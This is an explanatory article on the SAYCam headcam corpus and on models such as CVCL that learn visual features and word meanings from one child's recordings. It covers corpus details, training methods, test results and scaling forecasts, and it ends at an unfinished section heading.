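# Learning word meanings from one child's headcam recordings: SAYCam and CVCL

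## What is SAYCam, and why train models on one child's recordings?

SAYCam is a corpus of video from head-mounted cameras that three children wore between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) describes CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), a neural network trained on 61 hours of one child's recordings and on transcripts of what adults said to that child. The network learned to match many everyday words, such as "car" and "crib", to pictures of the things they name, although it started with no list of objects and no rules about what words can mean.

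Many psychologists had thought word learning too hard for so simple a learner.

### The puzzle of the word "ball"

When a child hears an adult say "look at the ball", the adult might mean the round thing, its colour, the way it rolls, the rug underneath it, or only this particular ball. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the problem its standard form in 1960. In his example, a listener who does not know the language hears "gavagai" as a rabbit hops past, and the word could name the rabbit, its ears or the grass. Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) point out in *SAYCam*, the paper that introduced the corpus, that more evidence does not remove the difficulty in principle, because infinitely many meanings fit any set of uses. They add that the child has to learn both that "cat" refers to this cat and that the word also covers other cats, but not dogs or horses.

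Working out what a word means is even harder in a family home than in Quine's field. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* lists some reasons: speech reaches infants as a continuous stream, people talk about things that are not in the room, many words do not name objects, and adults often do not point. Children still begin to connect words with visible things at 6 to 9 months, and by 18 to 24 months they understand about 300 words on average, most of them nouns.

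Theories of how they do it fall into three families: association, built-in biases, and social or reasoning skills.

According to the association account, children keep track, over many occasions, of what tends to be present when they hear a word. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. If a child hears "ball" once with a ball and a shoe in view, and later with a ball and a cup, the ball is the more likely meaning. Linda Smith and Chen Yu tested the idea in 2007 and 2008 with adults and with infants of 12 and 14 months. In a typical experiment, participants hear invented words while they look at several unfamiliar objects (Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023, *What have we learned from 15 years of research*). They can't tell from any single trial which word goes with which object, and nobody tells them whether they are right. In Smith and Yu's studies, both the adults and the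 infants learned the pairings.

Researchers disagree about what goes on in the learner's head. On one view, many associations grow stronger or stay weak in parallel. On another, called "propose but verify", the learner holds a single guess about each word and replaces it when it fails. Roembke and colleagues judge that a mixture fits the data best, but they warn that the experiments use few words and objects and usually test people straight after training. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* that evidence from natural scenes is more mixed than evidence from the laboratory, and that verbs probably need far more help from the surrounding language than nouns do.

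The second family appeals to inductive biases, which are assumptions built into a learner that favour some conclusions over others before it sees any data. The best-known candidate is mutual exclusivity, the assumption that a thing has only one name. With this assumption, a child who knows the word "ball" and hears "whisk" while looking at a ball and a whisk will take the new word to name the whisk. Another is the shape bias, a tendency to extend a new name to things of the same shape.

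Every learner has inductive biases, so the dispute is about which kinds children need. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) distinguishes generic biases from domain-specific ones. Standard image networks have generic biases. They treat complex patterns as built from simpler ones, and a pattern as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Neither assumption is about objects, categories or words, unlike mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each object has only one name.

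The remaining family consists of social and reasoning skills. A child can follow an adult's gaze or pointing finger, or infer what the adult is trying to achieve. These cues can work together with association. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* cites a word-learning model by Yu and Ballard that performed better once it also used social cues. Attention alone can mislead infants because they tend to attend to whatever is most salient. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* notes that this leads them to the right object only when the named object is the big, central one. Otherwise the infant links the word to a distractor and needs experience on other occasions to correct the mistake.

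All three accounts have laboratory support, but Vong and colleagues argue that this evidence, often gathered from children of different ages, does not show how much each mechanism matters.

### What a model can and cannot test

Computer models of cross-situational learning existed long before CVCL, but they represented what the child saw as symbols rather than images. A typical input paired the words "look", "a" and "ball" with the symbols BALL and SHOE. Critics objected that whoever prepared those symbols had already solved much of the problem, since a real room is cluttered and does not come divided into labelled objects. Using headcam video answers much of this objection because the network receives pixels instead of prepared symbols.

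One reason to think children need strong biases and special social skills to learn words is that the task looked too hard without them. If a generic network can learn what many words refer to from only a slice of what one child saw and heard, that reason no longer holds, at least for those words. Such a result would show that a mechanism of this sort could suffice, but it would leave open whether children use it.

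Vong and colleagues state that their result does not rule out mutual exclusivity, social cues or the other candidates, any of which might improve learning further. There is already some evidence that an added bias can help, even if a model can start learning words without it. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a model with an added bias towards picking out objects and following them through a short stretch of video. This model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than CVCL on a 15-category version of one of the standard tests.

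The network also differs from a child in ways that could help or hinder its learning. Unlike an infant, CVCL read typed transcripts with clear gaps between the words and went over the same recordings many times. But it could not touch anything or decide where to look. Orhan and Lake make a similar point about their own vision models. Their results may overestimate what a child could learn from the same video if brains cannot run the training algorithm that neural networks use, but they may underestimate it because the models are passive. These differences would also have made a failure hard to interpret, since a network that learned nothing from 61 hours might simply have needed more hours or a better camera.

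The child shaped what the camera recorded by turning towards interesting things, picking them up and getting adults to talk about them. CVCL has no social reasoning of its own, but it benefits from the child's social behaviour. So its success is better evidence against the need for built-in word-learning rules than against the importance of social interaction.

Pooling recordings from several children would give more data, but children have to learn from their own experience, and a pooled dataset would offer a variety of homes and objects that no single child meets. Some words also have meanings specific to one household. Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023) sorted the vocabulary in child S's transcripts for *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience* and found that "marmite" was the name of one of the family's cats.

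### How the families made the recordings

SAYCam is named after its three children, who are labelled S, A and Y. Sullivan and colleagues report that all three families spoke only English, each child's mother was a psychologist, and none of the children had siblings during the recording period.

The camera was a small Veho camcorder worn on a headband, near the centre of the forehead. A fisheye lens widened its view from 47 by 36 degrees to 109 by 70 degrees. It recorded at a modest 640 by 480 pixels and up to 30 frames per second, and the sound was often poor. When a child persistently refused to wear the camera, the parents put it down nearby, so some videos are not from the child's point of view. A spreadsheet included with the corpus lists these videos.

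The plan was to record twice a week, once at a fixed time and once at a random time, wherever the child happened to be. A session ended when the battery ran out or after 90 minutes, and most lasted 60 to 80 minutes. But most of child Y's recordings were made between 7 and 10 in the morning, and recording of this child stopped early because of the COVID-19 pandemic and the birth of a sibling. Each month the parents also filled in a standard vocabulary checklist, which lets researchers find videos from before a child knew a given word.

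College students transcribed the speech, noting the time, the speaker and any relevant objects. By the time of the 2021 paper, they had transcribed 16.5% of the corpus, or more than 235,800 words. Child S had the largest share of transcribed speech, so the early language models, including CVCL, used his recordings. The videos show identifiable people in their homes, so they are not open to the public. Researchers apply through Databrary, a repository for developmental video, and must show they are authorised investigators with ethics training at an institution with an ethics review board.

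Published totals for the corpus differ. Sullivan and colleagues themselves give two, "more than 415 hours" in their introduction and "well over 500" in their results, and Wang and colleagues repeat the lower one. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, count about 500 hours, while Orhan and Lake count 472. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) has 478. Where a breakdown by child exists, it at least locates the gap:

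| Child | Home | Age when recorded | Hours in Orhan and colleagues | Hours in Orhan and Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Near Adelaide, Australia | 6–30 months | 221 | 194 |
| A | San Diego, then New York State | 8–31 months | 141 | 141 |
| Y | New York State | 7–24 months | 137 | 137 |
| Total | | | 499 | 472 |

The two counts differ by 27 hours, all from child S's recordings. The reason for the difference is unclear. Vong and Lake (2026) still use the breakdown from the higher count in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*.

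These differences matter much less than the gap between the corpus and a child's full experience. Vong and colleagues estimate that their 61 hours cover about 1% of the child's waking time over the period. All 221 hours would cover about 2.5% of waking time over the two years they span, assuming twelve waking hours a day. Orhan and colleagues estimate that researchers would need roughly a hundred times more video to match the visual experience of a two-and-a-half-year-old.

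The sample is also too narrow to represent children in general, since it consists of three English-speaking children of psychologists. Child S was diagnosed with autism at age 3, after the recordings ended. Vong and Lake cite earlier research that found only limited differences between what caregivers say to autistic and to typically developing toddlers, which suggests that his language input was not unusual on that account. That research doesn't show whether he looked at and handled things in a typical way, which also affects the video. *The BabyView dataset* (2024), which describes a newer headcam corpus, criticizes earlier collections for their low resolution, sparse metadata and small number of children.

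### Embeddings, self-supervised learning and the two tests

A neural network turns each image or word into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in CVCL) that represents it. One can think of an embedding as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The usual measure of how alike two items are is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), called cosine similarity. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After successful training, the embedding of the word "ball" is close to the embeddings of pictures of balls.

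The networks in this line of work use self-supervised learning, which means training on raw data with a task made from the data itself. For example, a network might be trained to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same video frame, which doesn't require anyone to label what the frame shows. Avoiding labels matters for the argument because a network trained on thousands of hand-labelled pictures would have had a kind of teaching that children do not get.

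Researchers use human labels only to test the network. The main test, Labeled-S, uses frames from child S's own videos. Orhan and colleagues built it from the transcribers' notes on what the child was looking at. They kept the 30 most common labels, dropped "mom" and "book" because they had far more frames than the others, cleaned the remaining data by hand, and removed classes with fewer than 100 frames. This left about 58,000 frames in 26 classes.

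Researchers use Labeled-S in two ways. In the vision studies, they freeze the trained network, fit a simple classifier on top of it using half of the labelled frames, and score the classifier on the other half. This tests whether the embeddings contain enough information to tell 26 classes apart once the classifier is given labels.

The word-learning studies add no labels. They test the network on 22 concepts that child S both saw and heard named, using a four-way forced choice modelled on experiments with infants. The network gets a word and four images, only one of them from the right category, and picks the image whose embedding is most similar to the word's. Guessing scores 25%, and CVCL scored 61.6%. Accuracies from the forced-choice and classifier versions therefore cannot be compared directly. The forced choice also has a flaw, which is that categories such as "kitchen", "floor" and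 "table" can appear in the same frame, so Vong and colleagues ran a second version with 15 categories that do not overlap.

Labeled-S also tests the network on familiar rooms and often familiar individual toys, so a model could do well by recognising one particular crib. The Konkle test, named after the psychologist Talia Konkle, checks for this with photographs of single everyday objects on a white background, unlike anything in the child's video. The original CVCL study used 64 categories from this collection in a four-way forced choice, and Vong and Lake later used 60 whose names appear in all three children's transcripts. Orhan and Lake fitted a classifier to 240 categories of the same photographs, so Konkle scores from the vision studies cannot be compared with those from the word-learning studies either.

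## What can a model learn to see from a child's video without labels?

The word "crib" is easier to learn if you can already see that a crib viewed from above and one viewed through its bars are the same kind of thing. CVCL started with some of this ability because its vision network had already been trained on child S's video, without words or labels. This line of work began in 2020, when Orhan and colleagues trained networks on SAYCam using temporal classification.

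### Temporal classification

The method uses the time of recording in place of human labels. The researchers cut the video into numbered episodes of 288 seconds each, which makes about 2,760 episodes from child S's 221 hours. They then trained the network to predict which episode a single frame came from.

The network turns a frame x into an embedding f(x). A final layer gives each episode k a score, w_k · f(x), where w_k is a list of weights learned for that episode. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

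p(k | x) = exp(w_k · f(x)) / Σ_j exp(w_j · f(x))

Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct episode. The researchers then discard the final layer, freeze the rest and fit a linear classifier using labelled data. This classifier can only separate groups of embeddings with flat boundaries, so it scores well only if the frozen network already separates the categories.

Training a network to predict episode numbers works, even though the numbers have nothing to do with cribs or cars, because the things in a room change slowly while the pixels in a headcam video change constantly as the child turns. Within five minutes the same toy may appear from the front, from the side, half hidden by a hand and blurred by movement. All those frames have the same correct episode number, so the network does best by responding to whatever persists across them, regardless of viewpoint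 or blur. Often that is an object, but it can also be the wallpaper, because nothing in the task favors the toy over the wall behind it.

On Labeled-S, the network trained on child S's video scored 60.4%. MoCo, a contrastive method, scored 46.6% with the same video. Contrastive learning pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes those of mismatched items apart, and MoCo's matching items were altered copies of a single frame. Orhan and colleagues also tried treating neighbouring frames as matches, which raised MoCo's score only to 49.3%. Matching neighbouring frames was therefore not enough, and grouping frames over several minutes seems to have mattered. Doubling the episode length to 576 seconds made almost no difference.

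On Labeled-S, the child-trained network also beat a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A peer reviewer of the paper by Orhan and colleagues attributed this to the child-trained network having learned from video from the same house. But the ImageNet network did much better than the child-trained one on Toybox, a set of videos of 360 objects, mostly toys, in 12 categories. In the harder version of that test, the classifier learns from 27 objects in each category and has to recognise the other three.

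ImageNet itself was a harder test. A classifier fitted to the child-trained network got 20.9% of ImageNet pictures right, which another reviewer called a pity. An untrained network of the same design got 1.2%. The comparison with the untrained network is more useful for judging what a child's video can teach. It shows that a few weeks' worth of footage from one home helps a network sort photographs of things that mostly never appeared there.

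### Three children and nine tests

Orhan and Lake repeated the experiment with newer methods and trained a separate network on each child's video. Their best method, DINO, uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Each copy receives a differently cropped and recoloured version of the same frame, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the two improve together. Unlike temporal classification, DINO treats each frame separately and ignores their order.

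They tested the networks on nine tasks. Seven were classification tasks, including Labeled-S, the Konkle photographs, ImageNet and a dataset covering 365 kinds of places. The other two required the network to mark which pixels belonged to an object. They then expressed each result as a percentage of the score of a network trained on all of ImageNet, and averaged these percentages across tasks.

| Training data | Average score relative to full ImageNet |
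|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| Kinetics: 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5% |
| SAYCam: all three children | 70.2% |
| SAYCam: child S | 69.7% |
| A random 10% of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| SAYCam: child A | 66.5% |
| Ego4D: 200 hours of headcam video from adults | 65.6% |
| SAYCam: child Y | 64.5% |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6% |

The standard errors are 6 to 8 points for most rows, so the order in the middle of the table may mean little. The similarity between the three children's results is more informative. The children lived in different homes and did different things, but their networks scored within about five points of each other, so the result does not depend on anything peculiar to child S.

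Child S's video matched 10% of ImageNet, but with about 27 times as many images. Its 194 hours, sampled at five frames per second, come to about 3.5 million frames, while a tenth of ImageNet is about 128,000 photographs. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and one household contains a limited range of things. Adding the other two children's video more than doubled the hours but raised the average by only half a point.

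One of the 2020 reviewers had raised the possibility that the findings came from the algorithm and had little to do with the child's point of view. The rows for Ego4D and Kinetics bear on this. Adults' headcam video (Ego4D) worked about as well as children's, and YouTube clips of people performing various actions (Kinetics) worked slightly better. On these measures, a child's view shows no sign of being especially good training material. Orhan and Lake caution that broad averages could hide finer differences, and that the datasets differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

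The learning task matters much more than the choice of child. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) compared several networks trained only on child S's video. One trained with DINO scored 72.8% on Labeled-S and 81.1% on recognising Toybox objects, so what it learned was useful beyond the child's home. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of short clips, scored 58.8% and 33.4% on the same tests. Object recognition may be the wrong test for a video model, since *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) found that video models trained on one child's recordings could learn to recognise actions from a few labelled examples.

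### Backgrounds and missing details

The networks had trouble separating objects from their surroundings. One of the nine tasks, CORe50, uses 50 objects filmed against 11 backgrounds. Orhan and Lake trained the classifier on six backgrounds and tested it on the other five, so a network that relied on the background would have scored close to the 2% expected from guessing. The child-trained networks did better than that but worse than the one trained on all of ImageNet. Maps of which parts of a picture most influenced the network also showed this difficulty. They often covered roughly the right region, but missed small objects or spread onto whatever was next to them.

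One would expect temporal classification to make a network rely on the background like this, but these networks were trained with DINO, so the training task can't be the whole explanation. Networks trained on small portions of ImageNet had the same weakness. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may need to see objects against many different backgrounds before it learns to ignore the background, and a child's high chair is nearly always in the same kitchen.

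They also trained networks to generate images, and had them complete pictures from the top half. The network trained on child S's video usually got the colour, texture and rough outline right, but failed at details such as a dog's legs. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it scored 55.1 for the Konkle photographs. A generator trained on all of ImageNet scored 24.0, and one trained on only 1% of ImageNet scored 43.5. Further training on about 2,000 Konkle photographs improved the child-trained generator's score to 31.5. But a generator trained on those photographs alone scored 33.1, so the child's video added very little.

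Orhan and Lake conclude that children may not need an innate ability to pick out objects, because generic networks learn to do it reasonably well. They leave open whether networks could match humans with more video alone or would also need a built-in bias towards objects.

### Orhan's two forecasts

Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, tried to estimate by extrapolation how much more video networks would need to reach human-level accuracy. He combined SAYCam with films and adults' headcam video to get 1,301 hours, then trained networks on all of it and on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it. He tested them on ImageNet and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses. In an earlier experiment, two trained people had made errors on 5.1% and 12.0% of the pictures after seeing 13 labelled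 examples per category. Orhan therefore set 90% accuracy as the human level and gave his networks the same number of examples, about 1% of ImageNet's labels.

With all 1,301 hours, temporal classification reached 42.6% accuracy and DINO reached 43.7%. Each tenfold increase in video added about the same number of percentage points. If these trends continued, reaching 90% would require about 0.9 million years of continuous video for temporal classification and 1.4 billion years for DINO.

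These forecasts are very sensitive to small differences in the slopes. DINO got the worse forecast partly because it did better with very little video. It started almost 9 points ahead of temporal classification at 1.3 hours and finished about level, so its line was flatter. The slopes work out at roughly 7 points per tenfold increase in video for temporal classification and under 5 for DINO. Extrapolated that far, this small gap makes the forecasts differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The 95% confidence interval for DINO runs from 30 million to 300 billion years. Doubling the labelled examples to 2% of ImageNet cut the forecasts for temporal classification and DINO to 6,400 years and 2.3 million years, respectively.

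Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, came to a very different answer. The earlier study had varied only the amount of video. This time he also varied the size of the network and the resolution of the images, and trained 78 networks on up to 4,971 hours, mostly from Ego4D. He fitted their accuracy with a product of three terms:

accuracy = (α_n log n + β_n) × (α_d log d + β_d) × (α_r log r + β_r)

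Here n is the amount of video, d is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network), r is the number of pixels per image, and the α and β values are constants estimated from the results. If D and R stand for the second and third terms and the logarithms are to base 10, ten times as much video raises accuracy by α_n × D × R. A larger network has a larger D, so it gains more from the same extra video. If Orhan had added the three terms instead of multiplying them, extra video would have raised accuracy by the same amount for every network.

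| | 2021 forecast | 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Video used | 1,301 hours | 4,971 hours |
| Largest network trained | 88 million parameters | 633 million parameters |
| Largest images | 224 × 224 pixels | 476 × 476 pixels |
| Best accuracy reached, 1% of labels | 43.7% | 59.8% |
| Forecast with 1% of labels | 90% after 0.9 million to 1.4 billion years | 83.5% after 2.3 years |
| Forecast with 2% of labels | 90% after 6,400 to 2.3 million years | 93.6% after 2.3 years |

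The 2.3-year forecasts assume a network of 2.5 billion parameters and images of 952 × 952 pixels. When Orhan kept the network at its smallest size and the images at 224 pixels, the 2023 results again implied between 1 million and 100 million years, so the two studies do not contradict each other about data.

Whether the later forecast reaches the human level depends on how many labels the model uses. With 1% of the labels, as the human participants had, it falls 6.5 points short. Orhan argues for 2% because people have already heard many of the objects named before they take part in such an experiment. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how many labelled examples would make the comparison fair.

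The formula also has no upper limit. One more doubling of video, parameters and pixels would take the 2% forecast above 100%, so the formula can't hold far beyond the measured range, and the forecast is close to the point where it must fail. SAYCam's recordings are also too low in resolution to supply the detail the forecast requires. The forecast's 2.3 years assumes no sleep. It amounts to 20,000 hours, or about four and a half years at twelve waking hours a day, which is still well within childhood.

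### What later work did to the forecasts

In the 2025 version of *The BabyView dataset*, which accompanied the dataset's 868-hour release, Stanford researchers trained DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on increasing amounts of SAYCam and BabyView video and extrapolated the results as Orhan had done in 2021. By their projection, matching human accuracy on ImageNet would take more than 10 million hours of video, or over 1,100 years of continuous recording. That is far below Orhan's first estimate and far above his second, but the methods differ, since the BabyView team froze their networks and Orhan adjusted his to ImageNet.

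The individual results are as discouraging as the extrapolation. Training on SAYCam alone gave 52.5% on ImageNet (counting only the first guess), and adding 430 hours of BabyView gave 53.3%. Doubling the BabyView share left that score unchanged, and BabyView's sharper picture did not help. Training on ImageNet itself gave 77.6%. The pessimistic half of Orhan's work has therefore held up. With a network of fixed size and methods of this kind, more child video improves category recognition very little.

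The 2023 forecast is still an untested extrapolation, because the BabyView experiment increased the amount of data but not the size of the network.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) changed the learning task instead. Its network receives one whole video frame and a random 10% of another, in small square patches, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds apart, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame already shows what everything in view looks like, so the patches from the second mainly show what has moved. This pushes the network to represent appearance and motion separately.

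The researchers can then use the trained network without fitting a classifier. To find the outline of a cup, they shift one small patch of the cup and compare the network's predictions with and without the shift. The network predicts that the rest of the cup will move with the patch and the table will stay put, so the pixels that move are the cup. A similar comparison tracks points from one frame to the next. It also gives depth when applied to two images taken from slightly different positions, like the views from two eyes.

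After training on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children, the network was competitive with specialised, label-trained systems at tracking motion in real videos. It was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. At outlining objects, it rivalled some label-trained systems but fell slightly behind SAM 2, which was trained on a very large set of human annotations. Aw and colleagues used the specialised systems as a stand-in for human performance and did not test people on these tasks.

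They then trained the network on 132 hours from a single child, about two weeks of waking time, and it did about as well on most tasks. This held even when training made a single pass through the recordings in order of the child's age, shuffled only within short periods such as a day. The result weakens the objection that such networks succeed only by going over the same video many times. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes related work by Yang and Ren (2025), whose networks learned from a single pass with a small memory of past frames and came close to the results of ordinary repeated training.

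The success of Aw and colleagues' model depended on built-in structure. Performance fell substantially when they hid equal shares of both frames during training, and it also fell when they kept the network but replaced their what-if comparisons with the usual matching of embeddings. They describe their position as a form of nativism in which the architecture, the learning rule and the procedures for reading out answers are innate, while everything the network knows about the world comes from experience. Orhan had proposed in a 2023 paper to reach human-level recognition without substantive inductive biases. Aw and colleagues argue that scale is enough when data is abundant, but a learner with only a child's experience needs more structure.

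Physical understanding is more disputed. Aw and colleagues' network scored close to 100% on most parts of a new test in which a hand moves one or two objects. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), whose title is more sceptical, examines SAYCam-trained models with a method borrowed from infant research. A model is counted as correct if its predictions are further off for a physically impossible video than for a matching possible one. The two tests are not equivalent, because Aw and colleagues' test covers only very brief events and leaves out object permanence, the understanding that a hidden thing still exists.

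The work by Aw and colleagues also does not overturn the BabyView result, because it does not cover categories. Their network can separate a cup from the table and predict how the cup will move when a hand pushes it, but they did not test whether the network groups that cup with other cups.

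## How did CVCL learn word meanings from 61 hours of recordings?

CVCL added words to the kind of vision network that Orhan and Lake had trained on child S's video. It was trained on many pairs, each combining a headcam frame with something an adult said at about that moment. The pairs didn't indicate which word mattered or which part of the picture it referred to.

### The training data

Vong and colleagues built the pairs from transcribed recordings of child S between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The pairs contain about 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances totaling 225,000 words, so the average utterance has six words and sixteen frames. According to *Objects Before Words*, they took five frames per second from each utterance until the next one, up to 32 frames. At that rate, 600,000 frames cover about 33 hours, so nearly half of the 61 hours came too long after an utterance to be included.

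The 61 hours of recordings are estimated to be 1% of the child's waking life. Nineteen months contain 13,867 hours, and if the child was awake for half of them, the recordings cover 0.9% of that time. Vong and colleagues also estimate that the training set has 0.8% to 2.2% of the words the child heard, but this range doesn't match their assumption that the child heard 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, the 225,000 words in the training set would be 2% to 7% of the total over 19 months.

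The 61 hours include only the video paired with words. The vision network had already trained on the same child's video without words, probably for much more than 61 hours of footage. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) say CVCL used around 200 hours of video, which is close to the 194 hours from child S that Orhan and Lake used.

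### How the model matches frames to utterances

CVCL has two parts, one for vision and one for language. Vong and colleagues froze the vision network, so word learning could change only a final layer that turns the network's output into an embedding. The language part is a simple table with one embedding per word, and an utterance's embedding is the average of its words' embeddings. Averaging discards word order, so "the cat is on the chair" and "the chair is on the cat" get the same embedding.

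Training uses contrastive learning to match frames with utterances. The program takes a batch of N utterances and draws one frame at random from those that go with each. It then computes the cosine similarity s_ij between every frame i and every utterance j in the batch. The model's probability for the correct utterance, given frame i, is

p_i = exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)

and the loss for the frames is the average of the negative logarithms:

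L_frame = −(1/N) Σ_i log p_i

A second loss, L_utterance, does the same in the other direction, with the model choosing among the frames for each utterance. Vong and Lake give the total loss as L = ½ L_frame + ½ L_utterance. The constant τ, called the temperature, is 0.07 in CVCL.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and one frame shows a ball on a rug. The frame's similarity is 0.3 to its own utterance, "look at the ball", 0.3 to "time for your bath" and 0.2 to "where's the cat". Dividing by 0.07 and taking exponentials gives 72.7, 72.7 and 17.4. The correct utterance gets a probability of 72.7 / 162.7 = 0.45, and the loss for this frame is −log 0.45, or 0.81. If training raises the correct similarity to 0.5 without changing the others, the probability rises to 0.93 and the loss falls to 0.07.

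The low temperature turns these small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. With τ = 1, similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give the correct utterance a probability of only 0.39. The formula also makes training correct the worst confusions most strongly. In the first state of the example, training pushes the frame away from "time for your bath" about four times as hard as from "where's the cat", because the model gave the bath utterance about four times the probability.

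Training pulls every word in "look at the ball" equally towards the frame. But "look", "at" and "the" also occur with baths, cats and everything else, so they are pulled in many different directions. "Ball" is pulled in a similar direction more often, because balls are more often in view when somebody says the word. This is cross-situational learning without explicit counting or a list of candidate meanings. It also uses negative evidence, since a frame that occurs without a word counts against that word referring to what the frame shows.

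### What the controls rule out

Vong and colleagues compared CVCL with several altered versions and with two models that had far more or far cleaner data.

| Model | Labeled-S | Konkle test |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL with shuffled pairs | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with random visual features | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CVCL with vision trained from scratch | 58.3% | – |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
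| Linear probe (classifier fitted to labels) | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

For the shuffled version, the researchers paired each utterance with frames from some other moment. The model still had the same words and pictures, but its score on Labeled-S fell to about chance. So CVCL's success depends on what was in view when adults spoke, and can't come from the pictures alone, the words alone, or some quirk that makes the right answers stand out.

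The version with random features used an untrained vision network whose weights stayed fixed. It partly learned a few words, such as "sand" and "car", but scored only 38.0%, so co-occurrence is not enough by itself. The model also needs embeddings in which two views of an object such as a crib are already somewhat similar, or the chance to develop them as it learns the words.

In the version trained from scratch, the vision network had no separate pretraining and learned together with the words. It still scored 58.3% on Labeled-S, so the roughly 140 additional hours of video used for pretraining seem to have added only 3.3 percentage points. The score also changed little when the language network read the words in order (58.9%) or when the model was limited to a single frame per utterance (59.3%).

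CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 image–text model, learned by the same contrastive method from 400 million image–text pairs from the web. CVCL scored only 5.1 points lower overall and came within 5% of CLIP on 11 of the 22 words. But the comparison favours CVCL, because the test frames are blurred, low-resolution images from the recordings of child S, whose footage CVCL was trained on. The overlapping categories in Labeled-S also lower every model's score. *Objects Before Words* retrained CVCL and reported a score of 70.2% on the version with 15 separate categories.

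### One label for seven natural examples

Vong and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the frozen vision network using labelled frames. The probe scored 20 points higher than CVCL, so the visual embeddings contain a good deal of information that CVCL did not link to words.

The researchers then reduced the number of labels to see how many were needed to match learning from ordinary speech. The probe scored 77.2% with 10% of the labels and 65.9% with 1%, which was still a little better than CVCL. They compared the number of labelled frames in the 1% version with the number of times the same words appeared in CVCL's training utterances, and concluded that one labelled example is worth at least seven natural ones. This is a minimum because the probe was still slightly ahead, so even fewer labels would have been enough to match CVCL.

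This ratio describes one point on one test, and it doesn't mean that seven times as much speech could replace all the labels. The probe chooses from a fixed list of categories, while CVCL also had to learn embeddings for every other word in the transcripts. Still, seven is surprisingly low for a comparison between everyday speech and explicit labels. Vong and colleagues suggest that a child could learn many early words from between ten and a hundred natural pairings.

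### Objects on a white background

CVCL does much worse on the Konkle test, where it no longer has the advantage of images from the familiar house. It scored 34.7% on 64 words, while CLIP scored 99.4%. If we assume that a model either recognizes the correct answer or guesses at random, CVCL recognized it in 49% of trials on Labeled-S, where it scored 61.6%, but in only 13% of trials on the Konkle test. The claim that CVCL is comparable to CLIP therefore holds only for scenes like those in its training video.

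The comparison puts CVCL at a disadvantage, since the web is full of product photographs and child S's headcam recorded no images of this kind. Some of CVCL's knowledge still carried over. It scored above 50% on 16 of the words and between 25% and 50% on another 42, while the shuffled version and the one with random features were at chance. But CVCL recognized some examples of a word much better than others. For "butterfly", "bucket", "button" and "spoon", it got its best photograph right in 60% to 100% of trials and its worst in 0% to 13%.

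CVCL's accuracy on a word depended on both how often adults said it and how much its referent varied in appearance. The training set has 481 examples of "ball" and only three of "crib", yet the retrained CVCL chose the right frame for "crib" 94% of the time on Labeled-S. The child's crib looked much the same every day. Across the 22 Labeled-S words, Vong and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower for categories with more visual variety (a correlation of −0.48). "Toy", which can refer to many objects that look different, was one of the hard words. CVCL could still link a word to referents that looked different. Its single embedding for "stairs" was close to two separate groups of frames, one of indoor wooden stairs and one of blue stairs outside.

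Ke and colleagues looked for visual knowledge in CVCL beyond the words it had learned. They examined individual neurons, the units in the vision network that respond more strongly to some pictures than to others. They used CLIP to label each neuron with the word, from a list of about 30,000, that best fitted the pictures it responded to. To test "rug", a word missing from the transcripts, they took the neuron that best matched "rug" and chose whichever of four photographs activated it most.

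This method scored 76.8% on objects outside CVCL's vocabulary. On objects inside it, the method scored 79.5%, compared with 36.2% for the usual word test. The method's scores apply only to categories for which Ke and colleagues found a neuron, slightly under half of the 200 they tried. They chose the neurons partly with photographs from the Konkle collection, which they also used for the test, so the scores may be too high. Some neuron labels were clearly spurious, and even a randomised network appeared to have neurons for about 28% of the categories.

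The words contributed little or nothing to this hidden knowledge. A network trained only on the child's video, without speech, scored 78.0% on the objects outside the vocabulary. This is expected because the body of CVCL's vision network stayed frozen during word learning. Together with the linear probe, the result suggests that CVCL's weakness is in linking words to what it can already distinguish visually, and that better vision alone would not fix the Konkle score.

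### Why "hand" came to mean sand

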